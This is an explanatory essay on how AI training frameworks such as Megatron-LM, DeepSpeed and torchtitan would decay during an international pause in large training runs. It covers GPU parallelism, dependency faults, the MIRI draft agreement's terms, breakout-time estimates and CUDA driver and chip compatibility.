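# Software Rot in Open AI Training Frameworks During a Long Training Pause

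## Training frameworks and the software beneath them

A training framework is software that splits the training of one large neural network across many accelerators and synchronizes them. Accelerators are chips built for the matrix arithmetic used in neural networks, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA. The best-known frameworks with public source code are Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and torchtitan.

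Each of these frameworks runs on PyTorch, a numerical library, which runs on NVIDIA's libraries and driver, which run on a particular chip. Each piece's maintainers change it on their own schedule, so code that nobody has touched can stop working when something it depends on changes. Programmers call this software rot. Normally maintainers repair the damage quickly and few users notice. If an international agreement stopped large training runs for several years, much of that upkeep might lapse. It is an open question whether a competent team could then still train a large model with a frozen release, meaning a fixed version that receives no further changes.

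### Splitting one model across many chips

Training a large model takes more memory than one chip has. Each parameter, an adjustable number in the model, usually takes two bytes for its value and two for its gradient, the direction in which training should move it. Adam, the standard optimizer (the algorithm that applies the updates), also stores a more precise copy of the value and two running averages built from past gradients, at four bytes each. The total is 16 bytes per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, needs about 6,480 gigabytes for this training state, and an NVIDIA H100 GPU has 80. Eighty-one H100s could just hold it, with hardly any room for activations, the intermediate results that the GPUs keep until they have computed the gradients.

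Data parallelism, the simplest way to use many GPUs, does not help with this problem. Each GPU, or group of GPUs, holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of training text. The groups then average their gradients so that all copies stay identical. This speeds up training, but every copy carries the same optimizer state. Sharding the optimizer state removes this duplication. With d copies, each keeps 1/d of the state and updates only that part. DeepSpeed's developers introduced the idea in 2019 as ZeRO. ZeRO-2 also shards the gradients, and ZeRO-3 shards the parameters as well, which the GPUs then fetch from one another layer by layer.

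Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across GPUs. If a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A and the result by a matrix B, one GPU can take the left half of A's columns and the top half of B's rows, while a second GPU takes the other halves. Each GPU can do both of its multiplications alone, and the sum of their two results is the full answer XAB. The GPUs must exchange and add results in every layer, so engineers usually keep them inside one server, where the links are fastest.

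Pipeline parallelism splits the model's layers into consecutive stages, assigns each stage to a group of GPUs, and passes data from one stage to the next. Later stages sit idle while the pipeline fills, and earlier ones while it drains. With p stages and a batch cut into m pieces, a simple schedule leaves each stage idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. With 8 stages and 32 pieces, that is 7/39, or about 18%.

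A run can combine all of these, and the number of GPUs is then the product of the sizes:

GPUs = tensor size × pipeline size × data-parallel size

A tensor-parallel size of 8, a pipeline-parallel size of 8 and a data-parallel size of 16 require 8 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 GPUs. Tensor and pipeline parallelism split the 405-billion-parameter model into 64 parts of 6.3 billion parameters each. Each part needs 101 gigabytes of training state, which is too much for one H100. Sharding the optimizer state across the 16 data-parallel copies reduces this to about 30 gigabytes per GPU.

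The same rule appears in DeepSpeed's code. Navigara's *DeepSpeed* (2026), an automated analysis of the repository, reproduces the notes to its largest changes. In a note from July 2026, the engineer Masahiro Tanaka gives the number of GPUs in a pipeline stage as the tensor-parallel size times the data-parallel size. Users cannot set the data-parallel size in that mode because the program calculates it, so no configuration file can break the equation. Context parallelism, which splits long input sequences, adds another factor to the product. Expert parallelism, which is for models made of many specialised sub-networks, divides the stage's GPUs a second time without adding a factor.

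The checkpoint, the saved state from which a training run can resume, also depends on the layout. Each GPU writes its own shards, and the program that reads them back needs information about how they fit together. For example, DeepSpeed's ZeRO-3 mode rejects an ordinary checkpoint if the data-parallel size has changed since the save. DeepSpeed has a separate "universal" format for moving between layouts.

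### Three public frameworks in late 2026

The README of NVIDIA's Megatron-LM repository, *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core*, divides it into Megatron Core, a library of building blocks for parallel training, and Megatron-LM proper, a set of ready-made training scripts built around that library. NVIDIA moved development and automated testing into the open on GitHub in December 2025. The package page, NVIDIA's *megatron-core 0.20.1* (2026), dates that release to 19 November 2026, making it the fifteenth stable release of the year. NVIDIA has timed the code on models of up to 462 billion parameters and on as many as 6,144 H100s, with a utilisation (the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run uses) of up to 47 or 48%. NVIDIA did not train the models to convergence in these speed tests. On a model the size of GPT-3, utilisation fell from 47% on 96 GPUs to 42% on 4,608, because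 communication took up more of the time.

DeepSpeed began at Microsoft, and Microsoft's *DeepSpeed* (2026), the manual for release 0.19.2, dated 11 June, still carries the company's name. Development has since spread, and the largest changes in Navigara's list come from contributors at Anyscale, Snowflake and Intel, the most recent on 19 November 2026. Tanaka accounts for 33% of commits (recorded changes to the code). Navigara counts five active engineers, which is too low, since the notes to a single release in March, DeepSpeed's *v0.18.9 Patch Release*, credit at least seven contributors. The models that the DeepSpeed team lists as trained with its software include BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion, which was trained with DeepSpeed and Megatron together. DeepSpeed contains its own GPU kernels (small programs that run on the GPU, such as a matrix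 multiplication), and by default it compiles them on the user's machine when a run first needs them. This matters for ageing because DeepSpeed then needs a working compiler of the right version to run.

torchtitan comes from the developers of PyTorch. It is deliberately small: it shows how to combine the parallel methods that PyTorch already contains, and supports the Llama 3.1 models, up to the largest, without further work. In the README, PyTorch's *torchtitan*, the developers recommend the latest "nightly" build of PyTorch for the newest features, and each stable release of torchtitan names the particular nightly that it needs. No other framework of the three has such a close tie to one version of the layer below. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TorchTitan*, report tests on up to 512 H100s, where their combined optimizations made training of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 30% faster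 than an already optimized baseline. That is a twelfth of the GPU count in NVIDIA's largest test. According to Enterprise DNA's *torchtitan* (2026), an unreviewed listing that draws its figures from GitHub, version 0.4.0 came out on 28 October 2026, and in mid-November the repository had 110 open issues and a commit from the same day.

### The layers under one release

The table lists the layers of the stack, from the Python code down to the cables, using megatron-core 0.20.1 as the example. NVIDIA's requirements for the package don't cover the layers below PyTorch, so the last column gives a complete working combination from a 2026 DeepSpeed test. A dash marks a layer with no stated version.

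| Layer | What it does | NVIDIA's requirement for megatron-core 0.20.1 | DeepSpeed test, from Navigara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and its packages | Runs the framework's own code | Python 3.12 or newer; packaging 24.2 or newer; any NumPy | Python 3.12.12 |
| PyTorch | Stores arrays, computes gradients, starts GPU kernels | 2.6.0 or newer | 2.9.1 |
| Communication library (NVIDIA's is NCCL) | Moves and adds up data between GPUs | – | – |
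| Math libraries (cuBLAS, cuDNN) | Supply fast kernels for common operations | – | – |
| CUDA toolkit | NVIDIA's compiler and libraries for building GPU programs | – | 13.0 |
| Driver | System software through which programs control a GPU | – | 580.159.03 |
| Operating system | Runs the driver and everything above it | "OS Independent" | – |
| Chip | Does the arithmetic | – | Four NVIDIA H200s |
| Network | Links the servers | – | – |

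NVIDIA makes both the toolkit and the driver, but they have separate version numbers, and an operator can replace one without replacing the other. Whether a kernel runs under a new driver or on a new chip depends on the form in which the compiler stored it.

Every version number in NVIDIA's column is a minimum, so an installer that follows these requirements in 2031 will fetch the newest PyTorch it can find, even if nobody has tried megatron-core 0.20.1 on it. Pinning prevents this by recording the exact version of every dependency, so that the same set can be installed on another machine later. NVIDIA pins versions in its containers, which package a program with its libraries but still rely on the host machine's driver. NVIDIA's *Release v0.4.0*, the notes to one such container for its reinforcement-learning toolkit NeMo RL, lists Megatron Core 0.15.0rc3, PyTorch 2.7.1 and a base image numbered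 25.05, for May 2025, although the release dates from December. The lag seems intentional, or at least consistent with the company's advice. An older copy of the README, NVIDIA's *Megatron LM*, strongly recommends earlier PyTorch containers over the latest one for compatibility.

On AMD chips, PyTorch runs on a different stack, called ROCm, which changes just as fast. AMD's *Megatron-LM training performance testing version history* (2026) shows that between the January and February 2026 editions of the company's Megatron-LM container, ROCm went from 7.1.0 to 7.2.0 and PyTorch went from one build of 2.10 to another.

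### Why unchanged code stops working

In *Sustainable software and reproducible research* (2017), Konrad Hinsen, a researcher at the French national research centre CNRS, objects to the word "rot" because it wrongly suggests that the program has decayed. Writing about computational science, he calls the problem "software collapse" because a program fails when the software beneath it changes, as a building collapses when an earthquake moves its foundations.

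Hinsen divides scientific software into four layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure also used outside science, such as operating systems and compilers. The second is general scientific libraries like NumPy, the third is tools for a single discipline, and the top is scripts written for one project. Each layer depends on every layer beneath it, so a change in any of them can break it. His later article, *Dealing With Software Collapse* (2019), also includes hardware in the foundation.

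Training software fits this scheme fairly well. The driver and compiler belong to the bottom layer, PyTorch is the general library, and Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and torchtitan are the discipline-specific tools. The project layer contains the launch scripts and the configuration files that set a model's shape, learning rate and degrees of parallelism. Hinsen considers this layer the most vulnerable, since almost nobody maintains it after the project ends.

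He sees four possible responses: accept a short life and start again after a collapse, repair continuously, make the program robust to changes in the software beneath it, or build on foundations that don't change. He knows of no proven technique for robustness. The three frameworks rely on continuous repair, and DeepSpeed's record for 2026 shows how much repair that involves. In February its developers replaced calls that had begun to trigger deprecation warnings under PyTorch 2.10, according to the release notes listed under DeepSpeed. In March they restored compatibility with versions of PyTorch older than 2.4. In November Olatunji Ruwase of Snowflake fixed a batch of test failures on then-current PyTorch and CUDA, and moved the test machines from Python 3.10 to 3.12 because the development version of another library required it. Each of these breaks came within a few months of normal work,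 in a project with active maintainers. Without repair, the remaining choices are to keep the foundations unchanged or to rebuild.

When readers of a web forum objected to Hinsen's argument, he replied in *Why "collapse" (not "rot") is the way to think about software problems* that he had written for scientists who list their dependencies as "2.3 or higher" and regularly update their whole stack. Megatron-core lists its requirements in the same form. But if a team never updates anything, the lower layers don't change, and Hinsen himself gives the example of banks that have kept COBOL programs running for decades. He claims that changes in the lower layers can break the software built on them, but his claim doesn't cover how often this happens.

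*Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined 446 dependency faults collected from Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues. Constraints between components, mostly incompatible versions, caused 79.8% of them. In 36.3%, the cause lay in one layer and the symptom appeared in another. The layer that contains the driver, CUDA and cuDNN was a source of 94 faults, but only 14 showed symptoms there. TensorFlow, an older rival of PyTorch, dominates the sample, and the Stack Overflow posts end in 2021, so the exact percentages are out of date. Symptoms probably still appear in different layers from their causes, because an error deep in the stack still surfaces in whichever library made the failing call. A team reviving a frozen release would therefore need to understand even the layers it did not plan to change.

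### What counts as failure

Code that "no longer works" may fail to start, run slowly, or give wrong results, and some of these problems hurt a team much more than others.

Code that fails to start is the least harmful case, because the team finds out at once. In version 2.11, PyTorch's developers removed support for Volta, a generation of NVIDIA GPUs from 2017, from the prebuilt packages for CUDA 12.8 and 12.9. A framework that requires "PyTorch 2.6 or newer" may install one of these packages on a Volta machine and fail at its first GPU operation. Most of the faults that Huang and colleagues studied were similarly obvious, such as missing functions, libraries that the program could not find, and crashes.

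A slow run still produces the model, but it costs more. In a test on eight H100s with a 267-million-parameter model, a bug in DeepSpeed made each training step take 0.1265 seconds, compared with 0.0505 after the fix. With that slowdown, a two-month run would take five months. No error message appears, so only someone who knows what speed to expect will notice the problem. Performance faults make up 4.7% of Huang and colleagues' sample.

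Wrong results are the worst case, because a run can use its whole budget before anyone suspects a problem. In August 2026 Guokai Ma of Intel fixed a DeepSpeed fault that left some tensor-parallel shards out of saved checkpoints, without raising an error, when users combined tensor parallelism with ZeRO-3. That was an ordinary programming mistake, but a change in a lower layer can do the same kind of harm. Huang and colleagues traced at least 13 of the faults they collected to library functions whose behaviour had changed between versions. They also found 23 faults with symptoms such as abnormal accuracy or unexpected return values. Both counts are probably low, because such collections include only faults that somebody has noticed and reported.

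## What a training pause would freeze and what would keep changing

How a frozen release would fail depends largely on what the pause forbids. If engineers stop designing new chips, the hardware that today's GPU kernels were compiled for will still be available in ten years. If training stops but new chips keep arriving, everything beneath the framework will change while the framework stays the same. Published proposals for a pause differ on whether chip development would also stop.

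### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress, potentially for decades, towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. MIRI's staff regard such AI as a threat to human survival.

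The proposed agreement would impose a training cap, a legal limit on the computation used in one training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would not. Models that already exist when the agreement starts would have a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

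Some training allowed under these caps would still need a training framework. At 40% utilisation, 1,024 H100s would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A team could also continue training the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so 10²³ FLOP would cover about 41 billion tokens. The team would have to split the model across many GPUs, so it would want the frameworks to keep working.

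Article VIII of the draft restricts research on chip fabrication and on more powerful or more efficient AI chips. Factories could still make AI chips under monitoring, although the coalition's council could limit yearly output to replacements and modest growth. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip usually lasts only a few years. Operators would therefore replace worn-out GPUs with new copies of the same designs, and compiled kernels would still match them.

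Existing models would stay in service. Operators would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check that nobody used it for prohibited training. Enforcement could also change the lower layers, because Article VII would let the coalition's technical body limit the bandwidth between chips, their rate of computation or their numerical precision, and have monitoring mechanisms added to installed chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference (running a finished model), so slow connections would permit inference but prevent most training. An unchanged copy of Megatron-LM might start normally in such a data centre but spend most of its time waiting for the network.

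### Would maintenance be legal?

Article II of the draft defines the "methods used to create frontier models" to include parallelism strategies, model architectures and optimizers, so the frameworks fall within the agreement's scope. Whether the agreement restricts their upkeep depends on Article VIII, which has two published wordings.

The article in the paper restricts training-method improvements that would significantly raise a model's capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to develop it. Most upkeep does neither; for example, when DeepSpeed's developers replaced outdated PyTorch calls, they were only keeping existing features working.

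Their fix for the bug that had more than doubled the time per training step is harder to classify. Speed fixes usually don't change the number of arithmetic operations, so a regulator counting FLOP would probably see no saving, while one counting GPU-hours would see a 60% saving.

The other wording, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is broader. Its Article VIII restricts any improvement in "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", however small. Read literally, this includes the DeepSpeed repair and even a faster inference kernel in NVIDIA's math libraries. The article also restricts "distributed or decentralized training methods" without qualification. Programmers call any training on several GPUs distributed, so the phrase could describe everything the three frameworks do. The paper's version restricts only methods that would allow superintelligence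 to emerge outside monitored facilities or that would evade the caps. Its commentary shows that the main worry is training on many small, scattered clusters.

Neither wording sets a baseline for "improvement", so any repair to a broken release could count as one. It seems more sensible for regulators to compare the repaired code with the release as it worked on its first day. Maintainers could then restore lost functions and speed, but not add faster methods. It would still be doubtful whether they could port the release to a new generation of chips, because it never ran on those chips and the port would make training cheaper.

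A Research Controls division would decide what could continue by classing restricted research as either controlled, which would be allowed under monitoring, or prohibited. A public repository could probably continue under controlled status, since the division could already read every change. Prohibited status would end the project, because member states could not allow anyone to fund, host, teach or publish the work. Engineers could ask for a ruling beforehand, but the technical body's director could immediately change what was restricted if delay posed a security risk. That change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it. Because national agencies would impose penalties, many companies might tell their engineers to avoid the code altogether, and upkeep could lapse even if most of it were legal.

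Developers of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could also use only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. Before each run, they would have to submit all their training code and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A bug fix wouldn't need a new entry on the list, which covers methods rather than versions of code, but inspectors would still have to examine the changed code, and megatron-core alone had fifteen stable releases in 2026. To avoid repeated reviews, teams still training models would probably choose one approved version, pin its dependencies and avoid updates.

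Repairs during a run are also a problem, because the technical body would approve a set of small modifications in advance, and a fix for an unforeseen fault might not be among them. The procedure in Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* is looser. It lets a run go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days, although the agency can give itself more time.

### Plan A and growing compute

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a different proposal, *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two governments reach a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors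 count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

On this timetable, the frameworks would keep their largest users until 2035, so the frozen release would date from about then. Expert-level AI systems would also be available for repair work, unlike in a pause that began today. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would force AI laboratories to be more transparent. If that included their training code, a team restarting in 2040 would have much better public records.

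Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to ask how long such an agreement could last. In the model, installed compute doubles every six months and continues to grow during the pause. After t months it is

K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/6)

where K₀ is the amount at the start. Over Plan A's five-year pause, this gives 2¹⁰, or about a thousand times as much compute. The model measures only total capacity, so in principle the growth could come from more copies of old chips. A thousandfold increase would almost certainly require new designs as well, with new drivers and compilers to support them.

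More compute also makes cheating faster. Gan considers a country that starts six months behind the leader and secretly resumes development while the leader remains paused. It would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year, and 5.74 after two. In Gan's main example, a voluntary agreement is sustainable only while the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months, which holds until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8, about half the length of Plan A's pause. Gan describes these numbers, which depend on assumed costs and national payoffs, as illustrative. The model also leaves out software, so the cheating country effectively begins with a working framework.

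### Three cases, layer by layer

The table compares three cases. In the "all frozen" case, chip designs and training research both stop, and nobody trains a model large enough to need a framework. The MIRI draft could have this effect if inspectors withheld approval for every run that required it. In the "chips advance" case, training research stops but new hardware keeps arriving, as Gan's growth assumption implies. In the "capped training" case, teams keep training below a legal limit. The MIRI draft as written fits this case, although it would also freeze chip designs.

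Existing models remain in service in all three cases. Each entry gives the likely changes to a layer and its likely maintainers, both inferred from the proposals' terms.

| Layer | All frozen | Chips advance | Capped training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training framework | No changes; probably nobody | No changes; probably nobody | Fixes and approved methods; teams training under the cap |
| Python and its packages | New versions; general programmers | New versions; general programmers | New versions; general programmers |
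| PyTorch | Fixes and inference features; PyTorch developers and inference companies | The same, plus support for new chips; the same people | Training features also stay in use; the same people and training teams |
| Communication library | Fixes for models served on several GPUs; NVIDIA | Support for new chips and links; NVIDIA | Fixes for inference and moderate-sized training runs; NVIDIA |
| Math libraries | Fixes to inference kernels; NVIDIA | New kernels for each chip generation; NVIDIA | Fixes to inference and training kernels; NVIDIA |
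| CUDA toolkit | Fixes and support for new operating systems; NVIDIA | New chips added, old ones dropped; NVIDIA | Fixes, plus new chips if the agreement allows them; NVIDIA |
| Driver | Security fixes and perhaps monitoring functions; NVIDIA | The same, plus new chips; NVIDIA | Security fixes and perhaps monitoring functions; NVIDIA |
| Operating system | Security fixes and new versions; its usual developers | Security fixes and new versions; its usual developers | Security fixes and new versions; its usual developers |
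| Chip | New copies of old designs; existing manufacturers | New generations; existing manufacturers | Old designs under the MIRI draft, otherwise new ones; existing manufacturers |
| Network | Possible limits on bandwidth; data-centre operators | Faster links, or limits on bandwidth; data-centre operators | Fast links where inspectors permit training; data-centre operators |

The lower layers would keep their maintainers in nearly every case because inference depends on them too. A company that serves a chatbot needs a secure driver, a working compiler and fast matrix multiplication, whether or not anyone is training a successor. Large models often run on several GPUs, so many inference companies also need the communication library. The main exception would be a breakdown in verification. Under the MIRI draft, operators would have to switch off AI hardware if the technical body could not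 verify that it was not being used for prohibited work, which would remove much of the demand for maintenance.

Maintained libraries may still work poorly for training. Inference does not compute gradients, update optimizer state or add up gradients across data-parallel copies of a model. If few people train models, a new library version can break the code for these operations without many users noticing. NVIDIA or PyTorch's developers might even remove some of this code to simplify their work. A team returning to training could therefore have an up-to-date driver and PyTorch version, but find that the functions it needed had not been tested for years.

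The chips-advance case causes the most drift, because new hardware forces changes in the driver, the toolkit and the libraries, while nobody adapts the framework. If GPUs last only a few years, many of the machines that ran the old release would also be gone by the end of a five-year pause. The all-frozen case causes much less drift, but the framework has no regular users to notice the damage that does occur.

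Capping training should preserve the frameworks best, especially if research remains legal. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute cap alone does not pause AI development, because data and algorithms continue to improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Engineers would therefore have good reason to keep improving the frameworks, at least for runs of the permitted size. It is less clear how well this work would preserve the frameworks for larger runs, since some faults appear only at a scale that the cap forbids.

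### Restart and breakout time

The floor is the training ability that a competent team could recover from public code and records alone. A high floor would help with an agreed restart. Finke expects governments to end a pause by raising the computation limit in steps. With working public code, supervised teams could use each new allowance soon after it took effect. With a low floor, they would first have to repair the software, and companies that had privately maintained frameworks would have a head start.

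A high floor would also shorten breakout time, the time a party would need to go from permitted activity to a prohibited capability. Public code is available to countries outside the agreement and to members that plan to cheat, but how much it would help them depends on the hardware they already have. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the chip supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, so a few months of software repair would hardly matter. Their draft keeps the chips in service, so software would account for a larger share of the remaining delay.

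A country that still had to build a data centre could repair its software during construction. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months. But a government that diverted chips from inference would not have to wait for construction, so any software repair could add directly to its breakout time.

Gan's model can be used to estimate how software rot would affect the time other countries have to respond. The response window is the cheater's catch-up time minus the time the paused leader needs to restart development. Gan's main example sets this restart time to zero, which gives a window of 5.74 months after two years of the pause. If only the cheater has to spend three months repairing software, extending the trend in Gan's figures gives a window of about 8.1 months, which passes the 6.89-month test. If both countries need three months,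 the window is about 5.1 months, slightly shorter than with no software rot, because compute has grown in the meantime. If the cheater finished its repairs beforehand and only the leader needs three months, the window falls to about 2.7 months.

A group planning to cheat might well be able to prepare by maintaining its training framework during the pause. Under the MIRI draft, runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and the group could use 16 H100s outside any monitored facility. It could update the framework and test it on small models without breaking the training rules. If maintenance is legal, inspectors who found this work would have no clear way to distinguish it from preparation for an agreed restart.

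A low floor therefore gives little protection if the planned response to cheating is for the other side to resume training. The MIRI draft relies instead on responses ranging from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The responding country needs no working training framework for any of these, so any delay that software rot caused the cheater would give that country more time to act.

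## Which compiled code runs on which driver and chip

A frozen release is much more likely to break on a new chip than on a new driver. NVIDIA's new drivers run old programs almost unconditionally, but a new generation of chips runs them only if the programs' developers prepared for it when they compiled the code.

### From source code to a running kernel

NVIDIA identifies each chip's instruction set by a version number called the compute capability, which has a major and a minor part. It is 8.0 for the A100, 9.0 for the H100 (Hopper generation), and 10.0 or 10.3 for the data-centre chips of the next generation, Blackwell. For desktop Blackwell cards, it is 12.0. Machine code compiled for one major version does not run on another.

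NVIDIA's compiler works in two stages, as the company describes in *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing*. The first stage turns source code into PTX, an intermediate code for an imaginary chip. The second turns PTX into a cubin, which is machine code for a particular compute capability. Developers can store cubins, PTX or both in the finished program, with versions for several chips. The driver can also run the second stage, so it can translate stored PTX for a chip that did not exist when the developer compiled the program.

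When a user starts a training framework, PyTorch first queries the driver for the available GPUs. This query needs no compiled kernel, so it can succeed on a chip for which the installed software has no code. Any problem appears at the first GPU operation. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Compatibility Guide* (2026), a kernel launch then goes through these steps:

1. The CUDA runtime, a library from the toolkit, reads the chip's compute capability.
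2. It searches the program for a cubin with the same major version and an equal or lower minor version. If there is one, the chip runs it unchanged.
3. If there is none, the runtime looks for PTX for the same or an earlier compute capability. The driver translates it into a new cubin and keeps a copy, so later starts are usually faster.
4. If the program contains neither, the launch fails.

Suppose a program contains PTX for 7.0 and cubins for 7.0, 8.0 and 8.6. A chip with compute capability 8.9 runs the 8.6 cubin. No cubin matches an H100, so the driver translates the 7.0 PTX.

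A failed launch doesn't necessarily stop the program. NVIDIA demonstrates this with a small program that should print a greeting from the GPU. Compiled to a 7.5 cubin without PTX and run on an 8.9 card, the program printed the card's name and ended normally, but didn't print the greeting. The example omits error checks to keep it short; with them, the program would have reported that "no kernel image is available for execution on the device". PyTorch makes such checks, but a framework's own kernels need them too. Otherwise, the run could continue with an output array that no kernel had filled.

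### Drivers and toolkits of different ages

The most useful rule for a frozen release is backward compatibility, which means that a newer driver runs programs from an older toolkit. NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility* lists no further requirements for this combination. The Blackwell guide covers programs from every toolkit since version 2.1 (2009), as long as they include PTX. However, the guide includes a notice that it is not a commitment to deliver any functionality, so this established policy is not guaranteed.

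Running a new toolkit's programs on an old driver is more complicated. A team would face this problem if it installed a recent PyTorch on a cluster whose driver nobody had updated. Since CUDA 11, NVIDIA has allowed it within one major version of the toolkit, under a rule called minor-version compatibility. NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility* gives the oldest driver that each major version accepts:

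| Toolkit | Minimum driver |
|---|---|
| CUDA 11.x | 450 |
| CUDA 12.x | 525 |
| CUDA 13.x | 580 |

NVIDIA shipped CUDA 12.9 with driver 575, but programs compiled with it can run on driver 525, with three restrictions. Functions that need support from the newer driver return an error. The developer must name the target chip when compiling. The program also cannot rely on PTX, because the old driver's translator predates CUDA 12.9, so it needs a cubin that matches the chip.

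An operator can run code built for a newer major version of CUDA without replacing the whole driver by installing a forward-compatibility package. A driver consists of an operating system module that controls the hardware and a set of libraries that programs call. The package leaves the old module in place but supplies newer libraries, including a newer PTX translator, so the restriction on PTX no longer applies.

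NVIDIA's *Forward Compatibility* limits the package to data-centre GPUs, certain workstation cards and Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and other devices. Even on this hardware, it does not work with every driver. In late 2026 the package for CUDA 13.5, which contains the libraries of driver 620, worked on drivers 535 and 580 but not on 570 or 590. Operators would have to check the document's table for their exact driver before relying on the package.

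If a release doesn't pin its dependencies, installing it later could fetch a PyTorch version too new for the cluster's driver. PyTorch's developers announced in *Transitioning PyPI CUDA wheels to CUDA 13.0 as the stable (Release 2.11)* that they planned to make CUDA 13.0 the default for their main package index from version 2.11. An installer on a cluster with driver 535 could therefore fetch a version that needs driver 580 and cannot use the GPUs without the forward-compatibility package. The older version that the team originally used would still work.

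### Architecture-specific code

PTX normally works on newer chips because NVIDIA mostly adds instructions to it and keeps the old ones. But since Hopper, NVIDIA has also offered features that it guarantees on only one compute capability. Most of them involve tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply small matrices. To use these features on an H100, a developer compiles for sm_90a to produce a cubin or compute_90a to produce PTX.

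The resulting code loads only on chips with compute capability 9.0. Storing PTX doesn't help on later chips, because the PTX contains instructions that those chips aren't guaranteed to support. One of these is wgmma, Hopper's instruction for large matrix multiplications, which NVIDIA's driver does not translate for Blackwell.

This is a serious limitation for training code. Matrix multiplications account for most of the arithmetic in a large run, so developers tune the kernels for them most carefully, and these kernels are also the most likely to be architecture-specific. The build instructions for CUTLASS, NVIDIA's source code library for fast matrix kernels, specify an "a" target for both 9.0 and 10.0.

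A kernel stored only as 90a code would not run on a chip later than the H100. Developers can avoid this problem by also writing a more general version of each kernel and storing it as ordinary PTX. The program would then use the 90a kernels on an H100 and the general ones on a later chip, probably at lower speed.

NVIDIA introduced family-specific targets in CUDA 12.9. They have the suffix "f" and cover chips that share a major version. The table compares the three kinds of target according to NVIDIA's rules.

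| Target | Cubin runs on | PTX runs on |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 9.x chips | 9.0 and all later chips |
| 9.0a | 9.0 only | 9.0 only |
| 10.0 | 10.x chips | 10.0 and all later chips |
| 10.0f | 10.x chips | 10.x chips |
| 10.0a | 10.0 only | 10.0 only |

If a release were compiled for a Blackwell family target, its tensor-core kernels could run on 10.0 and 10.3 chips and on any 10.x chip that NVIDIA introduced later. H100 code can't use a family target, because those targets begin with Blackwell. Code compiled for a family target also won't run on chips of the next major version, which a team would probably be using after a long pause if chip development had continued.

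### One library without PTX is enough

A framework uses kernels from many libraries, and each library must include code that a new chip can use. In *Compatibility of older CUDA versions with RTX 5090 (Blackwell)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asks whether a container or a compatibility flag could make old software run on a new card. According to the answer, neither can help if the program links to even one library that lacks PTX.

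NVIDIA has prepared its own libraries fairly well for later chips. It says that cuBLAS and the Fourier-transform library cuFFT include PTX, and that version 9 of cuDNN can also run on later chips. However, cuBLAS has only limited forward compatibility for the newest low-precision number formats, and translating cuDNN's kernels on demand makes the first start much slower. NVIDIA also advises against running highly specialised tensor-core kernels in this way. Other developers may include no PTX at all, as is the case with the CUDA component of ONNX Runtime, a program for running finished models.

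PyTorch matters more for training. For version 2.11, its developers listed PTX in only one of three CUDA builds, the Linux package for CUDA 13.0, and only for compute capability 12.0. That package could in principle run on a future chip with a higher compute capability. The CUDA 12.8 package could not, even if cuBLAS and cuDNN loaded correctly. A team that had frozen its release on the CUDA 12.8 package would have to replace or recompile PyTorch to use such a chip.

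DeepSpeed compiles its own kernels on the user's machine, so they are a partial exception, but the compiler must support the new chip or at least produce PTX for it. CUDA toolkits up to 12.7 can make cubins for Hopper but not for Blackwell.

A team can check for missing PTX before it has new hardware by setting the variable CUDA_FORCE_PTX_JIT to 1. The runtime then ignores every cubin and the driver translates PTX instead, so a program without PTX fails. A successful run on an H100 doesn't seem to prove that the program is ready for Blackwell, although NVIDIA treats it as proof. PTX for 90a is valid on an H100, so it should pass there and still fail on Blackwell. The test may also miss kernels that the run never launches. It would be safer to inspect the files with cuobjdump, a toolkit program that lists the target of each stored cubin and piece of PTX.

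In another forum thread, *Embedding PTX with nvfortran to support future devices*, a developer reports that a customer forced PTX translation on a newer GPU and still got an error asking for a rebuild. The developer had compiled the program with the November 2023 version of NVIDIA's Fortran compiler. A member of the compiler team had earlier acknowledged a few bugs in its PTX generation, although he did not expect this developer to encounter one. The thread doesn't establish the cause, and the main frameworks don't use Fortran, but the failure shows that a program with stored PTX still needs to be tested on the real chip.

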